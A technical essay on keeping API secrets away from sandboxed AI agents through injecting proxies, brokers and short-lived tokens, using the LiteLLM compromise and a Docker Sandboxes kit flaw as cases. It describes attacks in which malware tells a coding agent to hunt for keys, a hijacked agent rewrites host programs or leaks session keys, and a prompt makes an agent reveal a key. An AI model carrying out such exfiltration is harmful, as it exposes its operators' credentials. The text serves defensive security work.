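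The second case, in October, goes back to May, when LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They removed the file but didn't revoke the key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces how an attacker later used the key to steal three GitHub tokens. The project's own release pipeline then published a compromised version of LiteLLM.

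That version contained malware that harvested credentials. It stayed on the Python Package Index for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

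Careless configuration adds to the risk. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways scanned on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no authentication. A feature that lets administrators add their own filtering code also allowed anyone with access to run commands as the machine's root user.

These cases don't tell us how often attackers break into injecting proxies. A gateway like LiteLLM has a database and an administration interface, and many are open to the internet, whereas a sandbox's proxy often accepts connections from only one computer. Nobody appears to have published a case of attackers breaking into a sandbox's injecting proxy. But the LiteLLM cases show that attackers look for programs that collect keys, and act within hours of finding a way in.

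### An honest proxy with the wrong instruction

A proxy can also leak a secret even when its operator is honest and no one has broken into its software. Docker Sandboxes had such a flaw, CVE-2026-136998, which Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs disclosed on 30 November 2026.

The flaw involved kits. A kit is a packaged configuration for an agent, which a developer can fetch from a registry, a Git repository or a local folder. It names the services the agent needs and the domains that should receive each credential. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker has asked the developer to approve a third-party kit's request and has saved the approval in a file. Docker gives this format for it:

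```yaml
bindings:
  anthropic:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.anthropic.com]
```

The proxy never consulted the saved domains when it inserted the key. It checked only that an approval existed for the service, here "anthropic", and then followed the kit's current list of domains. Let A be the approved domains, K the domains in the current kit and h the host of the request. The old and intended rules were

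old: inject if an approval exists for the service and h ∈ K

intended: inject if h ∈ A ∩ K

The two rules give the same result until the kit changes:

| Kit version | Approved domains (A) | Kit's domains (K) | Old rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | api.anthropic.com | api.anthropic.com | Sends the key to Anthropic | Sends the key to Anthropic |
| Malicious update | api.anthropic.com | collector.example | Sends the key to the attacker | Doesn't send the key |

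The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes how Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a server on the same computer. Kennedy approved a kit that named only api.anthropic.com, then replaced it at the same address with a version that named the test server. Docker created the next sandbox without asking for approval again, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server in readable form. The approval remained in effect even after the first sandbox was deleted. A malicious update could also add its own server to the sandbox's network allowlist, so the allowlist gave no protection.

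*Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) lists thirteen built-in services that shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. The flaw affected every version from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November, about eleven weeks later. On 1 December, The Hacker News knew of no attacks using it. Nobody had established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes, which store secrets separately, ever had the same fault.

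Kennedy and Docker scored the vulnerability's severity differently. Kennedy first gave it 9.3 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual ten-point scale, then lowered it to 8.2 because the developer has to fetch the malicious kit and the attacker can't simply reach the product over the network. On the newer CVSS 4.0, Kennedy's score is 6.9 and Docker's is 5.6.

The gap comes from whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. CVSS 4.0 scores damage to the vulnerable product separately from damage to other systems. Docker's rating, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), lists a high loss of confidentiality for Docker Sandboxes and none for any other system. A developer whose GitHub token was stolen would probably prefer Kennedy's view, since the harm happens at GitHub.

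TLS could not have prevented the theft, because the proxy would verify the attacker's valid certificate for collector.example and send the key over an encrypted connection to the server the kit specified.

Since version 0.55.0, the proxy has had to respect the approved destinations, and SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade and review their approvals. Endor Labs also recommends reviewing them again whenever someone reruns a kit from an address whose contents can change, such as a branch or tag. Specifying an exact version by its hash avoids silent updates. A publisher's signature is weaker protection because an attacker inside the publisher's release pipeline, as at LiteLLM, may be able to sign the malicious version too.

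### Who can write the instructions

The Docker flaw let a kit's author overrule the developer. The same danger exists wherever a less trusted party can edit something that controls what the proxy does.

fnox's rules may be in a file called fnox.toml in the project folder, which a coding agent normally needs to edit. fnox therefore hides these files when it runs the agent in its optional sandbox. It also stops the agent from creating any configuration file that doesn't exist yet but that fnox would read later.

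Docker has a similar problem with secrets that it fetches by running a command on the host. For example, a user can have it run `gh auth token` whenever the proxy needs a GitHub token. Docker warns users to keep such programs, and everything they load, outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could rewrite one of these programs and wait for the host to run it with the user's full permissions.

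### One large target or many small ones

Critics of interception object that it gathers secrets and plaintext in one place. Without a proxy, an attacker who hijacks one agent gets that agent's key. An attacker who breaks into a shared proxy gets the keys of every agent that uses it and can read their traffic.

Defenders of the proxy reply that the keys are much less safe with the agent, which runs code it has just downloaded and reads text from strangers, while the proxy is a single program with one job. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes s1ngularity, a malicious npm package that searched developers' computers for keys, tokens and wallets. It also checked for an installed coding agent and, if it found one, told the agent to do the searching. The attack shows why it is risky to let an agent read a key, though Docker sells the alternative.

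A simple model separates the two arguments. Suppose n sandboxes hold one secret each, and each has a probability p of leaking it within a year. A shared proxy holding all n secrets has a probability q of a break-in. The expected number of stolen secrets is

without the proxy: n × p

with the proxy: n × q

The proxy therefore reduces the expected loss whenever q is smaller than p, however many secrets it holds. To illustrate, with 50 secrets, p at 5% and q at 1%, the expected loss falls from 2.5 secrets a year to 0.5. But the chance of losing all 50 at once, which is what the critics fear, rises from almost nothing to 1%.

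Defenders may underestimate q for two reasons. First, a program with 50 keys is worth more effort to an attacker than a sandbox with one. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX to hunt for keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, another AI application. Second, a proxy may be large and still changing. Docker Sandboxes went from version 0.37.0 to 0.55.0 between 24 July and 30 November 2026, and the flaw that leaked keys arrived with the approval system meant to protect them.

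The critics' argument loses most of its force if each sandbox has its own proxy with only the secrets for that task. The worst case then falls from 50 secrets to one or two. Docker makes service secrets available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so a user has to ask for the narrower setting:

```sh
sbx secret set openai --sandbox my-sandbox
```

### Where the proxy runs

The defenders assume that the agent can reach the proxy only by sending it requests. Whether that is true depends mostly on where the proxy runs.

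| Location | Example | What stands between the agent and the secrets | What a break-in at the proxy exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same user account, no sandbox | fnox by default | Almost nothing | Everything the user can read |
| Same account, restricted agent | fnox with `--sandbox` | The operating system's restrictions | Everything the user can read |
| Host, outside a virtual machine | Docker Sandboxes | The virtual machine's boundary | The host user's stored secrets and files |
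| Separate machine | Infisical's standalone proxy | A network connection | Every secret that the proxy may fetch |
| A provider's cloud | Cloudflare, Vercel, LangSmith | The provider's isolation | Possibly the secrets of many customers |

fnox blocks other processes from reading its memory, but its developers warn that this isn't enough without a sandbox. Any program running under the same user account as fnox can read its configuration or run `fnox get` to obtain the secret. Without a sandbox, the placeholder prevents accidents, such as a key appearing in a log, but doesn't stop a hijacked agent from getting the secret.

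With `--sandbox`, the agent can connect only to the proxy and can't read certain common credential folders. It can still read most of the disk, so a key stored somewhere unusual remains exposed. On macOS, the agent can also still reach the Keychain through a system service.

**Host outside the virtual machine.** Docker's design places a stronger boundary around the agent, but the host and the sandbox still share some services. Kennedy had earlier found a flaw in `sbx cp`, Docker's command for copying files to and from a sandbox. The flaw let a sandboxed agent read or overwrite files on the host, including cloud credentials and SSH keys, without attacking the proxy. Faisal reports that Docker completed the fix in version 0.51.0 on 3 November.

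Secrets in the proxy's memory can also leak when the proxy crashes. In release notes from July and August, Docker (2026) describes excluding its background process from Windows Error Reporting so that crash dumps can't capture credentials. A later release stopped other users of the same computer from sending traffic through one of Docker's internal proxies.

Infisical's standalone proxy holds secrets on a separate machine that the agent cannot access. This concentrates access in the proxy's account, which needs permission to read every secret that any of its agents uses. Infisical's ready-made permission templates grant this permission for a whole project, but its documentation recommends narrower permissions for production. The proxy drops a secret from memory after an agent has been idle for about ten minutes, but an intruder with the proxy's own login could fetch it again.

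Separation also makes it easier to withdraw access. The proxy checks each active agent's permissions every 60 seconds by default, and stops adding credentials if someone has revoked those permissions. An agent with its own copy of the key could keep using it until the key expired.

A customer who runs an agent in a provider's sandbox already trusts the provider with the agent's memory and files. Moving the key from that sandbox to the same provider's proxy requires little new trust, and it protects the key from the agent. Sending a local agent's traffic to an outside company's proxy requires more, because it gives another party both the plaintext and the keys. Customers usually can't inspect how the provider separates one customer's secrets from another's, so they depend on its audits and contracts.

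### Parsing hostile HTTP

A hijacked agent or a malicious website can send the proxy any bytes, and the proxy must parse them while it holds the secrets. Ghosh's tests caught a request that named one host outside the tunnel and another inside it, which shows that a small difference in how HTTP is interpreted can send a secret to the wrong place.

LiteLLM's April flaw came from the same source, since the malicious commands arrived in an ordinary Authorization header. A safer programming language prevents only some flaws. LiteLLM is written mainly in Python and Docker's background process in Go, and both languages prevent most memory errors. But the flaw in the LiteLLM gateway was a misused string and the one in the Docker proxy was a missing comparison, and programmers can make those mistakes in any language.

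Refusing unusual input is generally safer than trying to interpret it. fnox rejects a request to a rule's host if the request's path contains a `..` segment, a backslash or an encoded dot, even if the rule doesn't restrict paths. A few legitimate requests will fail, but the proxy and the server are less likely to interpret a request differently.

Responses are harder to filter, because the proxy can't predict how a server might repeat a secret. When Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret (one the user has defined for a particular host), it searches the response for that secret as written and in JSON, percent and base64 encoding. Docker warns that this can't catch every case. A server could split the secret across two fields, for example, and the search doesn't cover WebSocket messages. The filter makes accidental leaks less likely, but the operator still has to trust the server not to return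 the secret.

An agent can also try to exhaust the proxy's memory. With fnox's default limit of 10 MiB per request body, 100 simultaneous uploads could occupy about 1 GB. If each sandbox has its own proxy, a crash stops only one agent. A shared proxy needs limits for each agent, or one agent could crash it and stop all the others.

### What the logs should record

Docker's policy log recorded the redirected connection as allowed but didn't record that the proxy had added a key to it, so the theft would have looked like any other permitted request. The log did include the host name, so users who ran an affected version can still search it for unfamiliar hosts. A user who finds one should replace the key, since the log can't show whether the proxy sent it.

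fnox's log is more useful here because it names each secret that the proxy inserts. A record like this made-up one would have exposed the Docker attack immediately:

```json
{"time": "2026-11-12T09:14:03Z", "sandbox": "fix-test",
 "secret": "anthropic", "host": "collector.example",
 "approved": ["api.anthropic.com"], "method": "POST", "status": 200}
```

The record contains the secret's name but not its value. An automated check could compare the host with the approved list and raise an alarm, even if the code that inserts the secret skips that comparison. This works only if the approved list in the log comes from the user's saved decision and not from the kit.

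The proxy should write the request log itself and store it where the agent can't change it. Infisical records when each service was last used and accepts reports of that use only from the proxy, because a compromised agent could forge them. But an intruder who controls the proxy can falsify its log. GitHub and the model providers keep their own records of how a key was used, and comparing these with the proxy's log could reveal requests that the proxy never reported.

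### Privacy

Security staff might want to log complete requests and responses so that they can reconstruct an attack. The log would permanently store prompts, source code and any personal data the agent handled, all of which the proxy otherwise holds only briefly in plaintext. It would also give attackers another target. An agent that answers customers' emails could fill the log with names, addresses and medical details within a day.

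Omitting request bodies from a log reduces what it exposes, but the remaining details can still be revealing. For example, a path such as `/repos/example-org/layoff-plan/pulls` could reveal that layoffs are planned. *IntentMiner* (2025) shows how an intermediary that follows the rules can still infer what a user wants from an agent's tool calls. Logs should normally omit query strings too, which are even riskier than paths because some services expect a key or an email address in them.

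Data protection law applies to any proxy that handles personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers reading and forwarding such data as well as storing it. A company has to limit what it collects, delete it when the purpose no longer requires it, and have a contract with any outside firm that processes it on the company's behalf. The provider of a hosted proxy would usually be such a firm. A company that runs the proxy on its own machine doesn't need that contract, but it still has to decide who can read the logs and for how long.

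Diagnostic files are easy to overlook. The `sbx diagnose --upload` command sends Docker a bundle of logs and crash information for support. According to Docker (2026), version 0.53.0 removes account names and some file paths from these bundles. An operator who handles confidential data should still read a bundle before sending it, because automatic filters remove only the kinds of data their developers anticipated.

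## When can secrets be added without interception?

A proxy that adds secrets needs to intercept TLS only if the client opens its own TLS connection to the service, the secret belongs inside the encrypted request, and the proxy can't get the session keys. An operator who can change any one of these conditions can add the secret without interception.

A few services don't need a secret in the request. For example, a company's internal service may accept any caller from a particular network address, so a proxy at that address only has to relay encrypted connections. But every program that can use the proxy then gets the same access, and the proxy can't limit that access to certain paths. For other services, the usual solution is to stop the client from opening the TLS connection itself.

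### Sending requests to the proxy's own address

Many client programs let the user change the address they call, known as the base URL. Claude Code normally sends its model requests to https://api.anthropic.com. These settings send them to a local proxy as plain HTTP:

```sh
export ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL=http://127.0.0.1:8080
export ANTHROPIC_API_KEY=placeholder
```

The proxy reads the request, adds the real key and opens the only TLS connection to Anthropic. It doesn't have to pose as Anthropic's server, because the client addresses its request to the proxy. The sandbox therefore doesn't have to trust an extra CA.

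In a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so the request needs a route to a proxy on the host. For containers with no network connection, Anthropic suggests mounting a Unix socket, a special file through which programs on one machine exchange data, and running a relay in the container that connects the local port to the socket. The plaintext never leaves the computer. If it crossed a shared network, others could read the agent's prompts and alter the model's answers.

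Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a similar design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an audit had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file. In the new design, each agent has a sidecar, a second container that shares its network connection and holds the keys. The agent sends model requests to localhost:8443/v1/messages, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards them to api.anthropic.com. The sidecar also limits the rate and size of requests. The abstract presents the sidecars as deployed, but a later section lists them as part of a planned move to Kubernetes. Maiti reports no test of them and doesn't specify whether the connection between agent and sidecar is encrypted, so the paper is limited evidence that the design works.

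If the proxy is on another machine, the connection to it needs encryption. Listen Labs sets the base URL to an HTTPS address that belongs to its proxy and gives the agent a dummy key. Clients already trust ordinary public certificates, so the proxy can use one for its own name. The sandbox's network rules allow connections only to the proxy.

An attacker who breaks into the proxy can still read and change everything it forwards, as with interception, but there is no CA key to steal. The proxy can also have a fixed destination, which prevents the agent from sending the secret to another host by naming two hosts in one request. For example, the proxy that comes with OpenAI's Codex accepts only POST requests to /v1/responses and forwards them only to OpenAI.

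A proxy on the same machine also needs protection from the agent. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* tells users to remove the agent's administrator rights or run it as an unprivileged user. Otherwise, the agent could read the key from the proxy's memory.

### Which tools accept a changed address?

| Tool | Where to change the address | Does it accept plain HTTP? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Anthropic's Agent SDK | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | Yes |
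| Codex | `base_url` in its configuration file | Yes |
| curl and simple scripts | The URL itself | Yes |
| git | `url.<base>.insteadOf` | Yes |
| npm | `registry` | Yes |
| gh, GitHub's command-line tool | `GH_HOST` | No |
| Programs with a fixed address | Nowhere | No |

Coding agents usually support this for their model requests, because companies often run their own gateways. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* covers the setting for the command line, VS Code, GitHub Actions and the Agent SDK. alcf-proxy's *Codex CLI* gives a configuration that points Codex to port 11445 on the local machine, where the proxy adds the real token.

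These settings don't affect the other programs that the agent runs. `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` leaves calls to GitHub unchanged, for instance, so git needs a setting of its own:

```sh
git config --global \
  url."http://127.0.0.1:8081/".insteadOf "https://github.com/"
```

A push to https://github.com/example-org/shop.git then goes to the proxy on port 8081, which adds the token and forwards the push to GitHub.

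The gh tool is harder to redirect. In March 2026, *feat* (lpcox, 2026) added a proxy mode to the gateway that GitHub uses for its agent workflows. The operator gives the proxy the real GitHub token and sets `GH_HOST` to the proxy's address. The proxy passed its tests with direct HTTP requests, but the two tests with gh couldn't run because gh requires HTTPS. lpcox left TLS for later work.

An operator can give the proxy a certificate for its own name. But public CAs don't issue certificates for local names such as localhost, so the client has to trust another CA, which brings back the trust-store problems. In GitHub's workflows, for example, `git clone` has failed because git didn't trust the local proxy's certificate.

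Some clients also bypass the proxy partway through a task. For example, GitHub's API returns long lists in pages, and each response contains the full address of the next page, which starts with https://api.github.com. A client that follows this address sends its placeholder directly to GitHub and gets an error. To prevent this, the proxy has to rewrite such addresses in the responses.

### Plain HTTP through a proxy setting

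The client can also keep the service's name and change only `https://` to `http://`. If the `http_proxy` variable is set, the client then sends the whole request to the proxy unencrypted instead of asking for a tunnel.

ZenML's *Credential proxy* demonstrates this with a sandbox, a proxy and an imitation wiki, each in its own container. The agent runs `curl http://wiki.local/snippets/durability`, the proxy adds the Authorization header, and the wiki returns the page. A user can inspect the sandbox and proxy containers during the run and find the token only in the proxy container.

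The example is deliberately simple. The sandbox can reach the wiki directly, but gets a 401 error because it has no token. It holds a password for the proxy, which a hijacked agent could use to request any path on the wiki with any method. ZenML recommends restricting paths and methods, and putting the agent on a separate network.

The imitation wiki uses plain HTTP as well, so the demonstration doesn't test a connection to a real service. For a service on the internet, the proxy would have to switch to HTTPS before sending the secret. The `http://` address is also risky if someone later runs the code without the proxy, because the program would send its request, and perhaps a real key, over the internet unencrypted.

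### Letting a trusted program make the call

An agent can open a pull request without sending an HTTP request. It can call a tool, and a trusted program outside the sandbox can contact GitHub. Agents often connect to such programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to language models. In Anthropic's example, an MCP server accepts git commands from the agent and forwards them to a proxy on the host, which adds the credentials.

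GitHub's agent workflows go further by delaying the agent's changes until it has finished. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read from GitHub through one MCP server but can only propose changes through another. After the agent exits, separate programs reject any kind of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove unwanted content such as secrets or URLs. A hijacked agent can't delete the repository unless the author has allowed deletions. But the agent also can't see whether GitHub accepted its pull request and correct it in the same run.

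The agent still needs to call a model. GitHub changes the address for those requests so that they go to a separate proxy, which holds the model provider's token. The two methods therefore work together without interception.

### CapSeal and Aegis OS

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a more general program, called a broker, that makes calls on an agent's behalf. The agent first asks for permission to make a particular kind of call, specifying the secret, the allowed method, host and path, and optionally a format for the body. If the broker's policy allows it, the agent receives a handle that refers to that permission. The agent then submits the handle with the data to send. The broker checks the data, adds the secret, makes the call and returns the response with any credentials removed.

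The handle works only in the session that received it. Each use also needs a new sequence number, a one-time random value and a recent timestamp, so an attacker can't record a valid call and repeat it.

CapSeal can also use SSH keys, which an HTTPS proxy can't add. The broker logs in to a specified machine, checks its host key, runs a command that matches an approved pattern and returns a limited amount of output. The agent never gets the SSH key or a connection it could use for other commands.

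Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems in which the agent had direct access to the secrets. When they prompted the agents to reveal an API key, both baselines leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. In the other security tests, no system leaked its SSH key or made a successful unauthorised call, so these tests don't show any improvement from CapSeal.

The broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP call and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. Both figures come from local servers, so they measure the time the broker adds, not how long a call to GitHub would take. The SSH figure also excludes connection setup.

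Aegis OS, a system for running coding agents, has an HTTP request tool that works similarly. The agent puts a placeholder in its request, and the system replaces it with the secret only if the host, method and path match the secret's rules. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, tested ten ways to misuse a GitHub token or leak data through a permitted host, including posting code to a public page, disguising a path with encoded dots and hiding a private key in the text of an issue. Aegis OS blocked all ten, and all ten succeeded when Zhao turned off the check. Zhao designed both the system and the attacks, so the result shows that the check stops these attacks but not how well it would stop unfamiliar ones.

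The tool helps only when the agent calls it. If the agent runs a test suite that connects to GitHub through Python's requests library, the library opens its own HTTPS connection and bypasses the tool. Zhao acknowledges that adding secrets to such connections would still require a temporary CA. A trusted program therefore works best for a few well-defined actions, and less well for software that relies on ordinary network access.

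### The vault test

The system that Kenney and colleagues tested in September 2026 stores secrets in a vault outside the sandbox. A record called a connector pairs a service with its secret, and the agent's code receives the connector's name. The vault then adds the secret to requests to that service's host.

The 16 probes covered seven subjects:

| What the probe tested | Number of probes |
|---|---|
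| Whether the vault adds the secret only for the right host | 5 |
| Whether environment variables contain a secret | 2 |
| Whether files contain a secret | 2 |
| Whether other websites receive the secret | 2 |
| Whether the calling code can see the secret | 2 |
| Whether the sandbox can get credentials from the cloud provider | 2 |
| Whether an authorised call works | 1 |

All 16 tests gave the expected result. The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no network access would have passed most of the others. Both requests to the addresses where cloud machines can often obtain credentials for their own account timed out after six seconds. OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error even while the GitHub connector was active, so the vault hadn't sent the GitHub token there.

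A separate check found that a connector for FRED, an economic data service, didn't work. FRED requires its key in the URL, but the connector put the key in the Authorization header, and FRED rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but moving a secret to a vault doesn't ensure that the vault sends it in the right form. An intercepting proxy can be misconfigured in the same way.

The vault may depend on interception. In the GitHub test, the vault added the Authorization header outside the process that prepared the request, but Kenney and colleagues don't explain where the TLS connection ended. The vault must have intercepted the connection if the code opened its own connection to GitHub, but didn't need to if the code handed the request to a trusted program. The probes are compatible with either design.

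### Sharing the session keys

A client could instead keep its TLS connection to GitHub and give the proxy the session keys. Many TLS libraries can write these keys to a file for debugging, usually when the `SSLKEYLOGFILE` variable is set. With the keys, the proxy could decrypt the request, replace the placeholder, and encrypt the result with a correct authentication tag. GitHub would need no changes. The client would receive GitHub's own certificate, so even programs that use certificate pinning would work.

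The client also has the keys to the connection that carries the real token. A hijacked agent could pass those keys to an accomplice recording traffic between the proxy and GitHub, and the accomplice could then decrypt the token.

With AES-GCM, the accomplice might not even need the keys. Let C be the encrypted placeholder that the client sent and C′ the encrypted secret that the proxy sent in its place. If the proxy reuses the same part of the keystream, then

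C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ S, so S = C ⊕ C′ ⊕ P

The hijacked client has both C and the placeholder P, so the accomplice only has to supply C′. Interception avoids this problem because the upstream connection uses separate keys that the client never receives.

The proxy could swap the placeholder and correct the authentication tag even if the client shared only H, the secret value behind the tag. The proxy couldn't read the rest of the request, so the client's prompts and source code would stay private. But it also couldn't check the path or see where the placeholder was, so a hijacked agent could get the token published in an issue.

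### Multi-context TLS

Multi-context TLS (mcTLS) gives a proxy access to only part of a connection. Naylor and colleagues published it in 2015 for network devices such as caches and filters. The client and server divide their data into contexts, each with its own read and write keys. A proxy gets the keys for a context only if both endpoints agree. Each record has three authentication codes, which let the server distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

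For the pull request, the client could put the headers in one context and the body in another. The proxy could then replace the placeholder in the Authorization header but couldn't read the source code in the body. Naylor and colleagues found little overhead in tests of a prototype. But the server has to support mcTLS, and public APIs such as GitHub's don't. The client also keeps the keys for every context, so a hijacked agent could help an eavesdropper read the token.

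In 2018, Bhargavan and colleagues found that mcTLS was insecure because an attacker could confuse the endpoints about which proxies were taking part. They proposed a replacement built from unmodified TLS 1.3 connections. mbTLS, a 2017 design, works with ordinary servers but gives the proxy session keys instead of limiting it to one context.

### Two-party TLS

In two-party TLS, the client and the proxy act together as one TLS client, and neither has the complete session keys. In the Diffie–Hellman version, the client picks a secret number a₁ and the proxy picks a₂. They multiply their public values and send the server the product:

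g^(a₁) × g^(a₂) = g^(a₁+a₂) mod p

The server replies with g^b, as in an ordinary handshake. The client can compute g^(a₁b) and the proxy can compute g^(a₂b). The product of these numbers is the secret they share with the server, but neither reveals its number to the other. They use secure two-party computation, which calculates a result from private inputs without revealing them, to give each side one random-looking half of every session key.

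The client and the proxy encrypt the request through a joint calculation, in which the client supplies the request with a gap for the token and the proxy supplies the token. The proxy never sees the rest of the request, and the client never sees the token. The connection looks like ordinary TLS to the server. The client holds only half of the keys, so it can't decrypt the token even with an accomplice on the network.

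That privacy makes it harder for the proxy to enforce rules. The joint calculation would also have to check the method, path and header to confirm that the token goes into the Authorization header of a permitted request. If the server repeats the token in a response, the proxy can't remove it unless the two sides filter the response jointly too.

This method is much slower than interception and uses much more data. Zhang and colleagues published a version called DECO in 2020, designed to let people prove what a website had told them. Its joint handshake took about 0.4 seconds on a local network and nearly 3 seconds over a long-distance one, after a longer preparation step. Documentation from around 2024 for TLSNotary, an open-source project with the same purpose, gives an estimate of about 25 MB exchanged between the two sides per connection, plus about 10 MB for each kilobyte sent to the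 server. At that rate, a 100 KB request to a language model would require about 1 GB of extra traffic. Newer methods may need much less, but an agent that sends its whole conversation with every request would generate an especially large amount of traffic.

None of the agent systems described here adds secrets with multi-context or two-party TLS, and no published product seems to do so either. Two-party TLS is the most private of these methods because it hides the request from the proxy and the token from the agent, but it is still far too slow for routine use.

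### Giving the agent a short-lived credential

An operator can also give the agent a real credential that expires soon and permits very little. The client then makes an ordinary TLS connection to the service. No proxy has to change the request, so certificate pinning, HTTP/2 and gRPC all work normally.

GitHub offers such credentials through GitHub Apps, which are registered programs with their own permissions. A trusted program outside the sandbox uses the app's private key to request a token that lasts one hour:

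```sh
curl -X POST \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $APP_JWT" \
  "https://api.github.com/app/installations/$INSTALLATION_ID/access_tokens" \
  -d '{"repositories": ["shop"],
       "permissions": {"contents": "write", "pull_requests": "write"}}'
```

`APP_JWT` is a temporary proof of identity signed with the app's private key. The agent receives only the resulting token, which lets it push a branch and open a pull request in one repository. The token can't delete that repository or read the company's other private repositories.

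A hijacked agent can still leak the token. A token stolen at a random point in its one-hour lifetime remains usable for 30 minutes on average, which is long enough for an automated program to copy the repository or push malicious code. The LiteLLM attacker took hours to start testing stolen Amazon credentials, so a one-hour limit would have made many of them useless. The limit wouldn't help against an attacker who uses each credential immediately.

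A short-lived credential is simpler than an injecting proxy but gives the operator less control. With the proxy, an attacker would have to keep working through the sandbox, where the operator can block or log requests. Short-lived credentials also depend on the service, since some services offer only long-lived keys, or permissions much broader than the task requires. Tasks that last longer than the credential need a way to deliver a new one to a program that is already running.

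The narrow permissions are useful with a proxy too, because they limit what a hijacked agent can do through it. Here is how the methods compare:

| Method | Changes to the client | Changes to the server | Who sees the plaintext? | Who holds the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | It must trust the proxy's CA | None | Client, proxy and server | The proxy |
| Changed address or plain HTTP to the proxy | A new URL | None | Client, proxy and server | The proxy |
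| Call by a trusted program | A tool replaces the ordinary request | None | The trusted program and the server; the agent sees its own input and the result | The trusted program |
| Shared session keys | It must send its keys to the proxy | None | Client, proxy and server | The proxy, but a hijacked client can help an eavesdropper get it |
| Multi-context TLS | New TLS software | New TLS software | Client and server; the proxy sees permitted parts | The proxy, with the same weakness |
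| Two-party TLS | New TLS software | None | The server; the client sees everything except the token | The proxy |
| Short-lived credential | None, apart from renewal | It must issue such credentials | Client and server | The agent, while a trusted program keeps the long-lived key |
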